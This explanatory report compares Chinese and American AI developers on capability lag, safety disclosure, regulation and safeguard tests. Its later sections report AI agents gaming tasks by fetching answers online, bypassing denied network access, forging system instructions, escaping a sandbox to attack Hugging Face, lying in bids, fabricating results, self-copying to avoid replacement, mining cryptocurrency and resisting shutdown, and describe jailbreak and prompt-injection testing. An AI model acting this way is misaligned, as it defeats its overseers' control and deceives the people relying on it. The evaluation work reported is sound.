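After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, some commentators thought China had already closed the gap. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI" and wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to K3's win over Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end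 coding tests.

The rankings were real, but they didn't support such a broad conclusion. K3 was still far behind in hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI, and by late November the best Chinese model trailed by 18 points on the Artificial Analysis index. To close the gap for good, Chinese developers would have to improve faster than American ones for years.

One way to do that would be to use chips more efficiently. A shortage gives Chinese developers a strong reason to find methods that save computing, and DeepSeek has found several. But American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and apply its methods to far more chips. If a method doubles what everyone gets from a chip, a tenfold disadvantage in computing is still tenfold. Some inventions help the larger company more. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, which saves more computing as training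 runs get bigger.

China's large pool of researchers could also help, but many of its best researchers work in the US. According to Qian, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. She also gives little weight to China's electricity supply, which is about twice the size of America's, because more power can't make up for a lack of advanced chips.

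Better Chinese chips would address the shortage itself, but they probably won't arrive soon. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, one Nvidia Rubin chip can do the work of 17 to 25 of Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chips, depending on which Nvidia figure is used. The AI Futures Project expects China to make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if American controls stay weak, and possibly not until the late 2030s if the controls become strict. Anthropic, which supports stricter controls, has published a scenario in which China catches up by 2028, but with American computing power.

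China could also catch up if American companies paused. Dario Amodei, quoted by Qian, warns that if the US slows down by more than its lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". With a seven-month lead, a six-month halt would leave one month. This assumes that Chinese developers would keep improving at the same pace. ChinaTalk disputes that, because they would have no new American models to learn from. The article estimates that without any help from American progress, China would be 13 or 14 months behind. It concludes that limits on American computing would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. By the doubling rule above, halving American computing would shorten the lead by about three months.

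That conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of how much China gains from copying. If the true gain is one or two months, Chinese developers would barely slow down, and a six-month American halt would remove most of the lead.

### What happened to a simple forecast

The simplest forecast assumes that the lag stays the same. In May 2026 the writer Nikita Ostrovsky used CAISI's eight-month lag to predict a Chinese model at GPT-5.5's level around February 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, so adding eight months gives late December 2026, slightly earlier than Ostrovsky's date.

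Whether a Chinese model reached GPT-5.5's level early depends on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 passed GPT-5.5 in July, after only twelve weeks. On Epoch's index, where GPT-5.5 scores about 158, K3 probably fell just short. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), gives a preliminary estimate of 155.5 for K3, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The fairest check is CAISI's scale, because the forecast started from the lag CAISI estimated. A Chinese model would need about 1260 points on that scale, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, is the obvious candidate.

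Predicting when China will reach today's American level is much easier than predicting when it will catch up. Suppose the gap is g points, and Chinese models gain c points a year while American ones gain a. Then

years to reach today's American level = g / c

years to catch up = g / (c − a), if c is greater than a

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. At that rate, Chinese models starting 8 points behind would reach today's American level in about seven months, but the gap would still be 8 points if American models improved just as fast.

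Small errors in the estimated rates of progress can change the projected catch-up date by years. scaling01 estimates that Z.ai gains 16.2 points a year and OpenAI 14.3. At those rates, Z.ai would close an 8-point gap in just over four years. If Z.ai's true rate is two points higher, it would take about two years, and if it's two points lower, the gap would grow.

The choice of index can also reverse the forecast. In July, scaling01 fitted trend lines to both countries' models, which projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's. The Artificial Analysis trends also projected that Moonshot would pass Anthropic in February 2027. That now looks unlikely, though the index's change of method makes it hard to compare July's scores with November's. Extending trend lines also means assuming that chip supplies and opportunities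 for copying won't change, and both changed this autumn.

### The visible gap and the real gap

All these forecasts use models that outsiders can test. The real gap is the time between an American company first having a model of a given ability and a Chinese company having one as good, whether or not either company has released it. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

visible lag = real lag − American delay + Chinese delay

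Each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the visible seven-month lag, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. If Chinese companies release immediately, the real lag is nine months and the American delay is two. Suppose the real lag then grows to ten months, while American companies start testing their models for five months before release. The visible lag would fall to five months, so China would appear to be catching up even though the real lag had grown.

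The lag depends heavily on which date it is measured from. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, selected partners got it on 7 April, and the public got a model of about the same ability, Fable 5, on 9 June. If scaling01's projection is right, Moonshot will reach that level around 23 December, which is ten months after the employees' access, eight and a half after the partners', and six and a half after the public's. RANE (2026) pointed out that the rankings that put Kimi K3 near the top in July left out Mythos because it wasn't public.

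Chinese companies may also start to hold models back. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, and according to Colville, a DeepSeek researcher said in November that the company was exploring limits on some of its models' abilities. If a company withholds only the weights, only the gap between open and closed models grows, and outsiders can still test the model through its API, though with more difficulty. Before Moonshot published K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. If a Chinese company kept its best model entirely internal, the gap would appear to widen even if it was shrinking.

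### What to watch for in 2027

If computing power matters most, the lag on CAISI's and Epoch's scales should grow past nine months as new American data centres open, and the Chinese developers with the fewest chips should fall behind the most. scaling01's trend line for all Chinese models reaches Mythos Preview's level around 7 March 2027, with a 90 percent range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. If no Chinese model, open or closed, has reached that level by the end of June 2027, China has probably lost ground.

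If copying matters most, the lag should stay at four to eight months even if the American advantage in computing doubles. But if the new defences against distillation work, it should grow, most of all for companies that relied heavily on American models, whichever chips they use.

A lag that shrinks across several evaluations in a row, including private tests and tests of hacking, would be evidence that China is catching up, as long as American companies are still releasing their models as quickly as before. A leading model trained entirely on Huawei chips, with logs to prove it, would also make it more plausible that China could catch up and keep up.

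An American pause of several months would help distinguish copying from independent progress. Chinese developers who depend on new American models would probably slow down within a few months of the last release. If Chinese developers kept improving their models at the old pace, Amodei's warning would look right.

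## What safety work do Chinese developers do, and what do they publish?

Chinese developers publish detailed reports on what their models can do, but until autumn 2026 they published very little about testing them for safety. In October, the research firm SemiAnalysis said it had found a specific safety result for only 31 of 857 Chinese models. Since then, Tencent has released outside tests of its newest model, and DeepSeek has paid for an independent assessment. China's binding rules mostly concern what AI services tell the public. They don't require developers to find out whether a model can break into networks or help someone make a biological weapon.

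### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis studied models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to a Reuters report on the study, carried by The Indian Express, a disclosure counted only if it gave a specific result for a named model on harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General claims that a model had undergone safety training or evaluation didn't count.

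By this definition, 3.6 percent of the releases had a published result. Only nine releases, or 1.1 percent, had one at or before launch, when it would most help someone deciding whether to use the model. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result specific enough to count.

According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the total includes 741 models meant for products and 116 research models. The researchers searched the model cards, launch notes and technical reports for each model. They did not count a result published for a company's flagship model as a result for that model's other sizes and versions.

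That rule is reasonable because a small model can behave differently from a large one in the same family, but it lowers the percentage. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published a thorough safety report on the largest, SemiAnalysis would count one release in eight, or 12.5 percent. A company that released only the largest size would score 100 percent for the same work. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking companies by their percentages because companies name and number their versions differently.

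The rule can't explain most of the result, though. Even if each of the 31 results stood for a family of ten models, the share would rise only to 36 percent. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering hacking, biological risks and loss of control (an AI system acting outside its operators' control). This finding doesn't depend on how model sizes are counted.

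The study has no comparable figures for American companies, so the 3.6 percent can't yet be used to measure the gap between the two countries. Reuters notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably do much better by the same count, partly because they release few sizes of each model, but a fair comparison would also have to include the many small models from Google, Microsoft and Meta.

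A model would count towards the 3.6 percent even if the company had published only a single refusal score, months after launch. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) changes the figure's meaning when it says that 3.6 percent of the releases were "accompanied by a published safety report".

### Untested or only unpublished?

Companies may have tested many of the other models privately. SemiAnalysis says that failing to find a result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. DeepSeek says in a general document about its models that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks and has internal systems for managing risk. The document doesn't count as a disclosure because it includes no result that a reader could match to a model.

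The LessWrong post *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk* says that DeepSeek did "no documented safety testing whatsoever" before releasing the weights of V3.2. The lack of documents supports that claim. The post also says that Chinese companies don't test new frontier models for dangerous capabilities, which goes further than the evidence allows, because companies may run tests without publishing them.

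There are signs that Chinese developers do safety work they don't publish. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a researcher who trains AI agents says their team takes some of its cues on safety from Western institutions such as METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. But unpublished tests are of little use to outsiders, who can't tell whether the testers tried hard to draw out dangerous behaviour, or what they did if they found some. A company with good results has a reason to publish them, so silence is weak evidence that the results were poor or that there weren't any. It is weak because a Chinese company might also worry that a report on its model's hacking ability would attract attention from regulators in Beijing or Washington.

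### DeepSeek's safety figures

DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1, published eight months after the model's release, included a safety section. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's own figures show that jailbreaks worked up to three times as often on its model as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek had little to gain from publishing this comparison, so the figure is more credible than a flattering one.

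DeepSeek says it solved the problem with a "risk control system". This is a system-level safeguard that doesn't come with the weights, so the worse figure, measured without it, is the relevant one for people who download them. Lingua Sinica's researchers doubt that the system was enough even on DeepSeek's own website, where they still got the model to give dangerous instructions.

### What technical reports admit about AI agents

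The most informative safety disclosures from Chinese companies are often about problems that came up during training. The main one is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It scored higher than human players but never finished the race.

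A coding agent can do something similar by looking up the answers. Developers normally train and test agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but some sandboxes have access to parts of the internet. Colville reviewed the technical papers that Chinese companies published in 2026 and found that Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported agents using their network access to look for answers on outside sites such as GitHub. DeepSeek disclosed the most, reporting that its model reached GitHub through other channels after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that an early version of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's training systems because more capable agents "explore more aggressively".

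None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing a security incident at another organisation, and Colville found no evidence of either from outside testers. But the papers cover only what each company chose to write about. MiniMax has disclosed reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, but neither it nor Moonshot has said whether its agents tried to leave their sandboxes. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to a few websites, the model went straight to GitHub.

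In late September, Alibaba compared its own Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox to find answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, so someone else needs to confirm its finding about GLM-5.3, but it had no competitive reason to report its own model's attempts. The researchers didn't measure whether any of the attempts succeeded.

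These admissions don't show that Chinese agents behave worse than American ones. American developers report reward hacking too, and a company that looks for the problem and writes about it will seem to have more of it than a company that does neither.

### Z.ai's staged release

According to *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026), Z.ai has said more than any other Chinese developer about how it manages the risks of open weights. On 14 August, it released GLM-5.3 first in its own coding products. It planned to let selected security partners test the model next, then open it to API customers, and publish the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. On its own servers, Z.ai added a classifier and a second system that monitors the model's reasoning for signs of harmful hacking. Downloaded copies have neither, so for those Z.ai relied on extra safety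 training, which it calls "deep safety alignment".

Moonshot had also published Kimi K3's weights days after launch, but Inferential Gap thinks Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to stage a release explicitly because of safety concerns. The plan had two weaknesses. First, Z.ai's blog post indicated that the weights would come out two weeks after launch, as they did, but setting a date in advance is hard to reconcile with waiting for the tests to finish. Second, Z.ai didn't say whether it would test what the model does after someone deliberately removes its refusals, although it concedes that no developer can control every later modification. Z.ai has avoided the first weakness with GLM-5.4 by setting no date for the weights.

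Z.ai also said that GLM-5.3 had found nearly 2,500 security flaws in real software. It listed them in a public ledger that recorded whether each flaw had been disclosed, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. Outsiders could use the ledger to check at least part of this claim. Colville reports that Z.ai has since removed the ledger and says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. He takes this as a sign that disclosure in China depends on the government's permission. Beijing does regulate how companies disclose software flaws, but Colville doesn't report an order to remove the ledger, and Z.ai had claimed that the ledger listed only flaws already public.

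Z.ai's record on its promises is mixed. It told investors that it was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. Signatories had until February 2025 to act on the commitments, but a group tracking their progress found no evidence that Z.ai had done so in any of five areas. In July 2026, co-founder Tang Jie wrote to staff that the company planned to spend about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The letter followed a volatile week for Z.ai's shares and also defended the company's spending to investors. Inferential Gap suggests testing the pledge by checking whether Z.ai starts hiring many interpretability researchers.

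### Outside assessments in autumn 2026

Three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent, have recently worked with outside testers. In September, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, examined the risks of Z.ai's open-weight models, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. In November, Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model and promised a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The 81-page card includes evaluations of severe risks by two outside testers, the Israeli-American start-up Alice and Fangcun AI of Beijing. Thorbecke says including such outside evaluations is a first for a major Chinese AI company. Tencent also says it limited the hacking material in Hy4's training data to defensive content, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity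 data*.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers five risk areas, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Concordia says that it designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results itself, that DeepSeek didn't review, change or veto the findings, and that the fee didn't depend on them. These are good terms for a paid assessment, though Concordia still has an interest in further contracts. It did publish unwelcome results, including cases in which the model resisted attempts to shut it down.

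The timing was worse, because Concordia published its assessment on 26 November, fifteen weeks after DeepSeek released this version of V4 Pro. By then, DeepSeek was due to have switched its API customers to V4.1-Flash, so most of them were probably using a model the assessment didn't cover. Fangcun tested an October version of V4.1-Flash without money or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. This made its testing independent of DeepSeek, but a group using only the public API can't see what DeepSeek did before release.

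### Safety frameworks and grades

A test result is more useful if the company has said in advance what it will do about a bad one. Many American developers have published frameworks that do this. The frameworks name dangerous levels of capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and list the protections the company must have in place before it releases a model that reaches them. A copy of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* from August 2025 lists twelve companies with such policies, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, but none from China.

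That had not changed for Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For its July index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. One of the experts, Yi Zeng, leads a safety institute in Beijing.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
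|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

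The three Chinese companies trail the leading American ones in every column, but America's xAI and France's Mistral also failed overall. Z.ai and DeepSeek both got a D in the December 2025 edition and have since dropped at least one grade step. The July grades are already out of date because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before GLM-5.3's staged release, Tencent's system card and Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek. The index doesn't include Tencent. The grades also depend partly on how much a company discloses, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, unlike Z.ai, didn't answer the institute's survey.

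### What Chinese law requires

China regulates AI services more heavily than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and a public chatbot generally needs a security assessment and registration with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, beginning with content that incites separatism or subversion of the state, followed by discrimination, commercial violations, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, plus a separate list of questions the model should not answer, of which it must refuse at least 95 percent.

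None of the 31 risks is about whether the model can break into a network or help design a weapon. The rules also apply only to services offered in mainland China, so they don't directly cover someone who downloads the weights abroad.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes much closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers. The version published on 14 September 2026 warns that models may acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them and hide their abilities. But according to SemiAnalysis, it imposes no requirements that depend on how capable a model is. Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, which could create obligations to address some of these risks.

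Government bodies also offer voluntary tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited companies to register their models for safety evaluations in June and July 2026. It planned to issue certificates and publish the results afterward. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register. China also has a network of institutions, launched in February 2025, that it describes as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

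A developer with a small safety team will first run the tests it has to pass, which in China are mostly about content. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. The grades in the table fit this explanation. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C- for current harms, better than Meta and xAI, but failed risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities. Meta and xAI did better on risk assessment than on current harms. The pattern is only suggestive, because the current-harms grade also covers matters such as military use and privacy.

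Regulation is probably only one cause. Chinese models were well behind the frontier until recently, so their developers may have seen little need to test for abilities that only the strongest models had. Z.ai and Tencent both expanded their safety work in 2026, after Chinese models had become much better at hacking, and no new law forced them to. If improved capability prompted the change, other Chinese developers are likely to publish similar tests as their models improve, even if Beijing doesn't require them.

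According to the December 2025 AI Safety Index, China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting give Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than their Western counterparts on some indicators (quoted in Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*).

### Who finds out about an incident?

Since 2025, Chinese rules have required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test environment and damaged another firm's systems, the government should find out, but customers and foreign researchers might not.

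American federal law has no comprehensive requirement for public disclosure either. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to a state office, but the state doesn't publish the individual reports. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in Congress this year, would require all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents, Hashim explains in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Larger companies would also need a yearly independent audit.

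In practice, the American public has learned more, though sometimes late and from someone other than the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an internal tool for installing software to get from a test environment onto the internet, then attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI published its own account. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed other incidents involving their agents.

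Colville doubts that a similar incident in China would become public, because the developer and any Chinese victim would both report it to the authorities and might be expected to tell no one else. A foreign victim could still speak out, as Hugging Face did. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium says she thinks a major security incident could lead Beijing to restrict open-weight releases, and that Beijing would probably keep what had happened to itself, as it did with COVID-19. So far there is no known Chinese case to test either forecast.

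### American commitments on the same terms

American developers publish more, but what they publish doesn't always bind them. The AI Safety Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. At OpenAI, company leaders can overrule the internal safety advisory group. The index also found that American safety frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

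Outsiders could see these pledges weaken because the companies had published the earlier versions. They would have no way to tell if DeepSeek or Alibaba loosened an internal rule this year. Some of the American disclosure is also a response to law, as Chinese content testing is. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

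## How well do the models' safeguards hold up in tests?

Results vary by model and by what the tester counts as unsafe. In CAISI's July 2026 tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building attacks on software. American closed models usually do better. But testers often run them with their hosts' filters on and run the Chinese models without filters, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

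People call a model unsafe for several reasons. It may answer harmful requests, such as requests for malware. It may refuse those requests until someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker may hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. Or a model may lie to its user or get around its operator's limits with no attacker involved. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it may reliably refuse harmful requests from its user but still follow instructions hidden in an email.

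### Harmful requests

CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests to test refusals, each a single message with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It made the purpose explicit because security staff have legitimate reasons to make many of the same requests. GLM-5.2 fully complied with only a small share of them.

CAISI then used ten browser-attack tasks from ExploitBench. It counted how many messages each model got through, up to 300, before the model refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that randomly refused a quarter of such tasks would still get through all ten without refusing about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). GLM-5.2 might therefore refuse occasionally, but it's very unlikely to have a safeguard that usually stops this kind of work.

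CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when a request isn't framed as openly malicious. The model apparently reacts more to a stated malicious purpose than to the task itself, and attackers have little reason to state their purpose.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, got a similar result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests, which is consistent with SaferAI's result if SaferAI's tasks, like those in ExploitBench, didn't state a harmful purpose.

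A model that refuses every request to build an attack would also hinder defenders, who build attacks to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The model's compliance with such requests worries SaferAI, but it made the model useful there. Neither test measures how often safeguards interfere with legitimate work.

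Other Chinese models helped with hacking just as readily. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. UK AISI said its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were "largely unimpeded by safeguards", though V4 Pro occasionally refused. Neither publication shows how the public versions of American models would have responded, and the K3 assessment tested American models with their filters off.

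GLM-5.2 did worse in biology. It answered sensitive questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, and in more detail, though less often than the other Chinese models. But CAISI graded only whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct. A detailed answer full of mistakes would count as a failure of the safeguards, even though it might be useless to someone trying to make a weapon. CAISI also keeps the questions private, which is sensible for this subject but means outsiders can't judge how many of them a biology student might reasonably ask.

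Refusal rates can also mislead, because a model that refuses more often may still give more unsafe answers. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four Chinese models on 9,415 safety questions in Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused 31.7 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 11.9 percent, yet 28.4 percent of Kimi's answers were unsafe, compared with 23.6 percent of DeepSeek's. Kimi evidently refused many of the wrong questions. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and MiniMax's M2.5 gave substantially fewer unsafe answers than either, so results for one Chinese developer are weak evidence about the others.

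### Jailbreaks

Early DeepSeek models had almost no resistance to jailbreaks. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1 in early 2025, and the model blocked none of them. Other leading models blocked at least some.

CAISI found much the same in September 2025. It compared R1, an updated R1 and DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. When CAISI used jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models responded to 94 percent of malicious requests and the American models to 8 percent, according to GovConExec. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent for the American models. The figures may differ because they cover different models or types of request,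 but the gap is very large in both reports.

In NIST's press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But the finding about R1 also has support from outside the government, because the Cisco researchers had found the same weakness eight months earlier.

GLM-5.2 did far better in July 2026. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and used the one that worked best on that model. Even then, GLM-5.2 complied with only a low percentage of the malicious hacking requests. Because a jailbroken model may agree to help but give a useless answer, CAISI also checked how useful the answers were by counting how many keywords each one contained from a checklist for that question. On the hacking requests, the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

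The jailbreaks also often made answers to biology questions less detailed. But GLM-5.2 already answered many of those questions without a jailbreak, so resistance to jailbreaks offers less protection in biology.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a report from the nonprofit FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested through DeepSeek's own API, refused every direct harmful request but failed almost completely under jailbreaks. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is inexact because FAR.AI and CAISI used different requests and jailbreaks. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested.

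Public jailbreaks are a fairly easy test, since Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to resist prompts already circulating, and a determined attacker would write new ones. CAISI says its results give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because people who run the weights themselves can also remove the refusals.

American closed models have similar weaknesses. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google and xAI can block a jailbreak for all their users once they learn of it. DeepSeek can do that on its own servers but not in copies people have downloaded.

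### Hijacked agents

An AI agent sorting someone's inbox might read an email that contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address. A well-protected agent treats the instruction as part of the email and ignores it, while a hijacked agent follows it. Agent hijacking, which NIST also calls indirect prompt injection, is a growing problem because companies increasingly let agents read email, websites and code written by strangers.

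In CAISI's September 2025 tests, attackers were 12 times more likely to hijack agents running on DeepSeek's models than agents running on American ones, GovConExec reports. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails or passed on login details in simulated environments. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded, since it could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent.

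To test GLM-5.2, CAISI built a simulated workplace with made-up emails, calendar events and documents. It hid instructions for four malicious tasks in each of these three places, making 12 combinations. For each model and combination, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, then ran the most successful one on a new set to check that it hadn't just succeeded by chance. None of these attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

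It did less well against attacks made specifically for it. CAISI used an automated system that tries an attack, sees how the model responds and looks for a better one. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five independent runs, so it's weaker evidence than the test with public attacks. It's also the more realistic of the two, because a serious attacker would adapt. In earlier experiments described by NIST, CAISI found that systems which resist known attacks can still have other weaknesses, and that testing repeated attempts may give more realistic results. If an attack succeeds 5 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

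1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

Even an attack success rate that looks low can be a serious risk for an agent that reads hundreds of emails a day.

Attackers can also practise on their own copy of an open-weight model as often as they like, without the developer or the eventual victim seeing the failed attempts. A closed model's host can at least watch for repeated attempts.

### Lying and getting around limits

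Both Chinese and American AI agents deceive people in tests. In late September 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 200 documents, which The Straits Times carried as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. The review identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tried to exceed their limits. It found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown on its own.

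In one of these studies, from March 2026, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents compete for customers' contracts. They told each agent what its product could do and what the customer needed, then asked it to bid. Agents made at least one false claim in 88 percent of sessions using Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview or Kimi K2, and in 84 percent using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. American models gave similar results. The Alibaba model isn't open-weight, so this test isn't evidence about open models specifically.

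These percentages could be high even if most of what the agents said was true. If an agent made ten claims in a session and each had a one in five chance of being false, 89 percent of sessions would contain at least one false claim. The study also found that deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points after the agents learned from earlier rounds. That rise can't be added to the first figures, since 84 plus 20 is more than 100, so either the researchers measured it differently or the first figures already include it. The rise is still worrying, because agents that learn from experience might learn that lying wins contracts.

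A separate study tested 11 agents with broken tools and missing files. Agents built on Chinese models and agents built on American ones guessed at answers, simulated results or fabricated files instead of reporting that they had failed. The researchers distinguish this from ordinary AI mistakes because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

Cases of agents crossing technical limits are rarer and harder to interpret. In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University reported an experiment in which a system running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct copied itself to another computing environment, without being told to, after finding information that it would be replaced. The developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported behaviour they had come across while building it. They said ROME had connected from an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and diverted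 computing power to mine cryptocurrency, both without instructions. Security systems detected and stopped this activity.

ROME is the more troubling case because nobody had designed the situation to provoke misbehaviour. It also shows the value of monitoring by the operator, which people who run downloaded weights have to set up themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that the Chinese examples were "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". He didn't consider them particularly dangerous yet, but he expected misbehaviour to become harder to handle as agents improve.

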